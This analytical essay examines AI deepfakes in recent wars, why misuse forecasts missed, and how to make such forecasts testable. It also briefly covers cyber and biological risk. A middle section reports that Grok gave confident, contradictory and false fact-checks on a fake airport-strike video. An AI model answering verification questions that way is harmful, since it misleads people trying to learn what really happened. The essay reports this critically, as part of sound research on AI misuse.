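A decline in Ukrainian support for the war would not prove that fake videos had caused it, because blackouts, casualties and years of mobilisation would lower morale even without them. A researcher would need to find that support fell faster among people who had seen more of the videos than among similar people who had seen fewer. Even that comparison could mislead, since platforms tend to show gloomy videos to people who are already gloomy. The possibility that the videos weakened support is a strong reason for uncertainty,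 but it cannot by itself show that harm occurred.

### Did the defences work?

Perhaps the fakes failed because people prepared for them, as Ukraine did for the Zelensky video. Byman and colleagues also recommended separate verification codes for orders, which would stop a fake voice from commanding troops however convincing it sounded. The Indian government credits its own response. Its press office, PIB, says the authorities countered Pakistani misinformation with facts and exposed the accounts behind it, but offers no measurement of the result.

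Cases with weak defences are a better test of how much rebuttals matter. Nobody had warned Russians about the fake Putin broadcast, yet there were no reports of people fleeing. Fakes did fool some Indian newsrooms when Pakistani denials were hard to see, and one fooled Kwaśniewski when he was alone on a call. Rebuttals therefore seem to explain some of the difference in whether people believed fakes. They explain less of the difference in whether people acted on them, because people mostly did nothing drastic even when nobody had warned them. The main exception is Tehran, where people doubted real warnings.

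The chain of command may have helped protect armies from deepfakes. Soldiers get orders from people they know, and presidents rarely use websites to order platoons to surrender. A cloned voice on a commander's own radio frequency would be a much harder test of this defence, but there is no well-documented public example of one.

### What would count as proof

Suppose a company abandons a village after hearing a fake order. To show that the fake was decisive, investigators would have to establish that the order arrived before the withdrawal and that the soldiers believed it. They would also need some reason to think the company would otherwise have stayed, such as neighbouring units holding their ground under the same fire. For a government's decision, they would need minutes or messages in which officials relied on the fake, and there would have to be no earlier plan to do the same thing.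 The forged quotations in the 2017 Gulf crisis would probably fail that test.

Armies are best placed to collect this evidence, since they hold radio logs and question prisoners. CENJOWS (2025), an Indian military think tank, says that India ran a real-time digital warfare cell under its defence staff for the first time during Operation Sindoor. Such a cell could record which fakes reached which units and what those units did next. But armies have reasons to withhold their findings or publish only the convenient ones. Social media companies know who saw a fake but not what those people did afterwards, so a full account would require both sets of records.

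CSIS wants every American combatant command to have a permanent task force that measures the effects of information campaigns. But according to *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Senator Kelly's office, a funding gap has left US Africa Command, whose area includes Sudan, unable to counter Russian and Chinese disinformation effectively. Kelly also said that Central Command had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one. Such a team could investigate whether civilians had ignored a genuine warning because they thought it was fake.

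## Why did the forecasts miss, and what does that teach about forecasting misuse?

Forecasters were mostly right about what forgers would try, but less reliable about what would happen once a fake existed, including who would see it and how other people would respond. Some sceptics expected small effects, which the record so far supports, but part of their case rested on counts of AI material that later wars exceeded.

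### Attention and production

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues reasoned that when software makes an attack cheaper, more people will attack more often. *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, a 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that the cost of making disinformation had never been the main obstacle. Getting a falsehood into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and generative AI doesn't reduce that cost.

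Their example was the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon. It was poorly made, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and a hoaxer could have paid a digital artist for ten minutes of better work. They attributed its spread to the blue check that made the posting account look like a news organisation, and to reposts by verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers.

Much of the wartime record fits this argument, including the Israeli firm STOIC's failure to find readers. One group of forecasters, Goldstein and colleagues, had also seen the problem.

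But the difficulty of producing fakes can also limit deception. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, saw no sign that people wanted falsehoods they could not already find. In June 2025 people did want footage of Tel Aviv in ruins, which no old clips showed, and AI clips met that demand. Easier production therefore mattered for a few days and for particular scenes.

### Cheap substitutes

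Forecasters often compared a deepfake with no fake at all, when they should have compared it with a fake made some other way. Kapoor and Narayanan made the better comparison for the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They took 78 uses of AI that Wired had collected and found no intent to deceive in 39. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or voice actor. Their estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars.

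In war the substitute is often cheaper still, because an old video needs only a new caption.

The saving is trivial for a government but decisive for someone living off X's payments. At $200 each, the 110 or so fakes that the New York Times found early in the 2026 Iran war would have cost a government about $22,000. But Timothy Graham estimates that a clip needed about 20 million impressions among verified users to earn $200, and a clip that costs almost nothing to generate can make a profit with far fewer. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is therefore strong for state propaganda but weak for fake battle scenes made for profit.

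### Expecting one dramatic event

Chesney and Citron's "decisional chokepoint" scenario depends on one recording at one critical moment. The Zelensky surrender video came close to this scenario, and it failed. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) see a similar habit in discussions of AI safety. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, they argue that focusing on vivid catastrophes risks overlooking harms that accumulate through everyday use. They call this argument the Trajectory Neglect Thesis.

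They focus mainly on chatbots and propose mechanisms to investigate, without assuming that repeated use is harmful. Anyone applying the idea to war needs the same caution, because a forecaster whose predicted dramatic event never happens can always claim that the harm is building up unseen.

The evidence that persuasion builds up with repetition is weak. *Don't Panic Yet*, which Simon and Altay published in July 2025, cites an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. It also cites research in which repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. If wartime fakes work the same way, repeating them would mostly strengthen a side's belief in its own invented victories and do little to demoralise its enemy.

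### Leaving out the defenders

Many scenarios described what the forger would do but not how anyone would respond. In the scenario of a fake order, for instance, the soldiers have no second way to check with their commander. Byman and colleagues did consider defences, and recommended verification codes. Hwang relied heavily on detection software, which has done worse than he hoped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad expert review of research on general-purpose AI, cites a study in which detectors performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on standard tests. In another study, warning labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos only from 10.7% to 21.6%.

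Two non-technical defences, quick denials and ordinary chains of command, seem to have worked best. A forecaster could have predicted both without knowing anything about AI.

### The uses that forecasters missed

Most forecasters imagined a hostile actor who wanted to deceive people for political reasons. Paid creators are different, since many probably do not care which side their clips help. Kapoor and Narayanan came closest to anticipating them in 2023. They warned that concentrating on malicious use would hide other harms, and noted that synthetic videos already had tens of millions of views on platforms that recommend clips for their content, regardless of who posted them. They did not connect this with payments or war.

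The forecasts were about fakes that pass for real recordings, so they could also easily miss openly synthetic propaganda, such as Iran's Lego-style videos. By the end of 2024 there was good evidence that AI had other political uses. In 19 of the 22 cases in Wired's database where candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, they apparently wanted to improve their material rather than mislead anyone. In Indonesia, cartoon avatars softened the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, who became president.

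The forecasts' most surprising omission was the use of chatbots as fact-checkers. X made its chatbot, Grok, free to use across the platform in March 2025, three months before the war between Israel and Iran. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) identified nearly 130,000 of Grok's posts about the conflict from 12 to 15 June. Almost half, roughly 65,000, concerned misinformation and verification. The Israel Internet Association counted 592 human fact-checks for the whole war. The comparison is loose, because many of Grok's posts answered the same question, but it shows that X's users turned to Grok for answers.

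DFRLab examined an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, which had more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged others to check with Grok. Users asked 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, Grok stated in 31% of its replies that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute or placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

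Grok's replies improved once the note appeared, and it cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. It was therefore most reliable after volunteers had checked the video. It was also suitably cautious about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, consistently saying in more than 170 replies that it could not verify the claim.

The problem recurred in the 2026 war. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* (2026) found that Grok also got the time and place of footage wrong and gave different answers depending on the language of the question. Kapoor and Narayanan had suggested in 2023 that software could draft corrections for people to review and vote on before publication, but Grok's replies went out without that review.

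### The same test for the sceptics

In 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan asked whether better technology and more skilled forgers would eventually make AI disinformation more effective, and answered "We don't think so." Part of their evidence was the small number of AI fakes. In the counts they cited, falsehoods made without AI outnumbered AI material by seven to one in the American election and by more than twenty to one in Bangladesh. Among the international fact-checks of the June 2025 war, the ratio was about four to one. Nine months later, the New York Times found more AI fakes in two weeks of war than Wired had collected in a year of elections worldwide. These counts used different methods, so the growth cannot be measured from them, but the 2024 totals are no longer a guide to what happens in a war.

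Other parts of the sceptical argument also depended on falsehoods being rare. Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote that people see far more reliable content than misleading content, so AI would have to increase the appeal of falsehoods 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news to give falsehoods the advantage. That multiple shrinks as falsehoods make up more of what people see. On the simplest reading, it would be only about four for someone who saw four reliable items for every misleading one. Nobody appears to have measured that ratio for people living through a war.

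They also acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that the effects might be larger elsewhere, which would include Iran during an internet blackout and Sudan during a civil war. *Don't Panic Yet* is likewise about elections in broadly democratic countries, so the Iran wars do not refute it, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence about war.

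The sceptics' claims about effects have held up better than their claims about volume. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, weeks before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, took a similar view of effects. It found that in experiments AI persuades people at least as well as non-experts do. In one, people changed their answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system and by 9 after talking to other people. But it found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread outside the laboratory, or more effective there than manipulation by humans. AI companies' investigations had found little sign that people widely shared the output of covert operations.

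The report gives three possible reasons why persuasion is harder in the real world than in an experiment: distribution is expensive, people hear competing views, and being wrong has worse consequences. The last reason helps explain why the wartime fakes that have circulated most successfully are ones that people can believe at no risk to themselves. A viewer thousands of miles away loses nothing by wrongly believing that Tel Aviv is in ruins, but a soldier who surrenders because of a false order may lose his freedom or his life.

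According to the report, AI-generated material makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. Brookings found that the share of Community Notes mentioning AI rose fivefold. The two measures differ, but the rise suggests that anyone who quoted the 1% figure during the 2026 Iran war was using a number that was already out of date.

### What would AI add?

Much of the disagreement is about the marginal effect. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for estimating how much risk open models, which anyone can download and run, add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The table applies the six steps to invented battle footage in the 2026 Iran war.

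| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Invented battle footage, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would do what, and with what resources | Paid creators and state outlets post strikes that never happened |
| Existing risk | How much of the harm occurs without the technology | Old and video-game footage already circulated at the start of each war |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Reverse image search, Community Notes, official denials |
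| Evidence of marginal risk | What the technology adds, given the risk and defences that already exist | New scenes with no earlier copy to find; no measured change in belief or action |
| Ease of defence | How people could respond to the added risk | Platforms can stop paying for fakes; labels and detectors help only a little |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could change the answer | Better tools, unseen sharing in private groups, effects that build up slowly |

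Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects including disinformation, phishing and biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show on its own that open models make the harm worse.

The method does not always give a reassuring answer. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but considerable risk in the creation of sexual images of people without their consent. Such images harm the victim even if few people see them, and the software that makes them runs on an ordinary laptop.

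They also acknowledged that the framework covers only known risks. It would not have led anyone in 2023 to worry about people using chatbots as wartime fact-checkers. Choosing the baseline is also difficult because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, it is often unclear whether the baseline should include the AI systems already in use. For a fake made in 2026, AI adds a lot compared with the tools of 2018 but very little compared with the generators of 2025. The paper also recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

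### Small chances and many attempts

A short calculation shows how alarmed and sceptical forecasters can look at the same process and reach different conclusions. All of the numbers here are invented. Each is the chance that a step succeeds if the previous steps have succeeded:

- The forger produces a usable fake: 0.95
- The intended audience sees it before anyone exposes it: 0.5
- They believe it: 0.1
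- They act on it: 0.05

The chance that one attempt succeeds is:

0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24%

If *n* attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.0024)ⁿ

Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 21%. A sceptic who says that almost every fake fails and an alarmed forecaster who says there is a one-in-five chance of a success somewhere can therefore both be right.

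Better fakes barely change the result if they improve only the first step. Raising that step's probability from 0.95 to 1 increases the chance of success over 100 attempts from 21% to 22%, while doubling the chance that people believe the fake increases it from 21% to 38%. Cheaper production has a large effect only if it increases the number of attempts. Ten attempts would give a 2.3% chance of success, compared with 21% for 100.

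By the same formula, 1,000 attempts would give 91%. Microsoft counted that many AI-generated videos for the Russian network Storm-1516 in three months, so the formula would make a success nearly certain every quarter. Either the invented chances are too high for those videos or the attempts are not independent. There are good reasons to doubt independence:

- Fakes released together compete for the same attention, so a hundred clips on one evening cannot each have an even chance of reaching their audience.
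- When people learn that one fake was false, they may distrust the next. Forgers learn from failure as well, which works in the other direction.
- Attempts share conditions. If a platform removes a network, all of its fakes fail together, and a blackout that silences denials helps every fake at once.

Shared conditions can greatly change the chance of at least one success. Suppose fakes can succeed in only one situation out of ten, such as a blackout, and each attempt then has a 2.4% chance, ten times the average. The average chance per attempt is still 0.24%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts drops from 21% to about 9%. When the bad situation does occur, the forger can expect more than two successes in 100 attempts. Under these assumptions, a long run of failures in countries with open media is weak evidence of what would happen in a country without open media.

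### What makes a misuse forecast testable

The failures described above suggest five things that a misuse forecast should state:

- **A defined harm.** The FBI's 2021 warning lacked one, so it came true too easily.
- **A date.** No election could disprove Chesney and Citron's "sooner or later".
- **A baseline.** A forecast that a harm will grow needs a figure for how common it is now, and the forecaster should say whether that figure already includes AI.
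- **A comparison with older methods.** Without one, a false caption that would have worked equally well counts as a success for AI.
- **A stated measure.** The 2018 cocktail bet had one, although a count of views measures reach and not harm.

A probability makes the forecast more useful still, because others can then score it. They can't score a claim that a deepfake "could" start a war. One common method is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)² across many forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does.

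Consider a warning from 2023, which Simon, Altay and Mercier quote, that people "will not be able to know what is true anymore". A testable version might read:

*By 31 December 2028, researchers will show a genuine video of an attack to at least 3,000 randomly chosen adults in a country at war. Among those who also read a claim that AI made the video, the share who say that the attack did not happen will be at least 10 percentage points higher than among those who read that the video is old footage from another country. Probability: 25%.*

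The numbers are placeholders. The harm is that people don't believe a real attack happened, and the measure is the share who don't. The claim that the footage is old allows a comparison with older methods. A third group who see the video without any claim would be the baseline. If the two false claims worked equally well, that would support Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that denying real evidence does not depend on the technology.

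The new forecast is much narrower than the warning it replaces. Someone could reasonably object that one survey can't fully capture a loss of shared truth, and could then propose a different measure. Sceptics who call the warnings "overblown" also need to say how large an effect they expect, because otherwise their claim can't be proved wrong either.

### Does the lesson apply to cyberattacks and biological weapons?

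Attention and belief are not the main limit on every kind of deepfake misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that AI would transform disinformation, but they worried about scams with cloned voices, which target one victim at a time and need no wide distribution. In one case, an employee who thought he was following his boss's instructions transferred €220,000 to a foreign account. The fake calls to politicians during the war in Ukraine also targeted individuals and needed no wide distribution.

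The general question is which step is hardest and whether AI makes it easier. In the invented calculation, making the fake was already the easiest step, so improving it achieved little. If that step instead had a 0.01 chance of success and AI raised it to 0.1, the whole attempt would be ten times as likely to succeed.

Cyberattacks are closer to that second case, because few people have the skill to find and exploit a flaw. Kapoor and colleagues still judged in 2024 that open models added little risk there, because defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. They acknowledged that this assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

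The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons to question that assumption. Defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, it notes, while attackers face no such constraint. One AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80% to 90% of the effort in an intrusion. But the report also finds that AI had so far mostly sped up or scaled up existing kinds of attack, and that there was no known real attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish. AI models have improved considerably since then.

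Researchers disagree more about biological misuse. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative. Kapoor and colleagues argued that language models have an easy substitute, since much of the dangerous information they can give is already on the internet, and that information may not be the main barrier. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a workshop where participants planned misuse as an attacker would. Adding AI tools made their plans more complicated and less efficient than simpler alternatives. The participants thought it more relevant that someone might corrupt a disease surveillance system, creating false alarms that hide a real attack or destroy confidence in the system. Like the liar's dividend, this could make people doubt accurate information.

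*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that the greater danger is underestimating AI. It cites a study in which 46 biology and biosecurity experts predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, but testing showed that it already had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that one model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, but that the effect on real risk is very uncertain because building a weapon also requires materials and practical work.

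The study that *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites is also a good model of a testable forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that the study asked experts for the risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that risk would change if AI models reached certain abilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including the one that testing showed they already had. That is a fivefold increase, or 1.2 percentage points, which amounts to a large number of expected deaths.

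Waiting to see what happens would be a poor way to judge this forecast. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is about 97% if the risk is 0.3% a year and about 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would barely favour the lower estimate over the higher. Forecasts about wartime deepfakes are easier to check against events, because there have been hundreds of attempts and many of the failures are public.

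Researchers who study biological risk have to test an earlier step instead. In 2025 Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills, and forecasters predicted the result. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.
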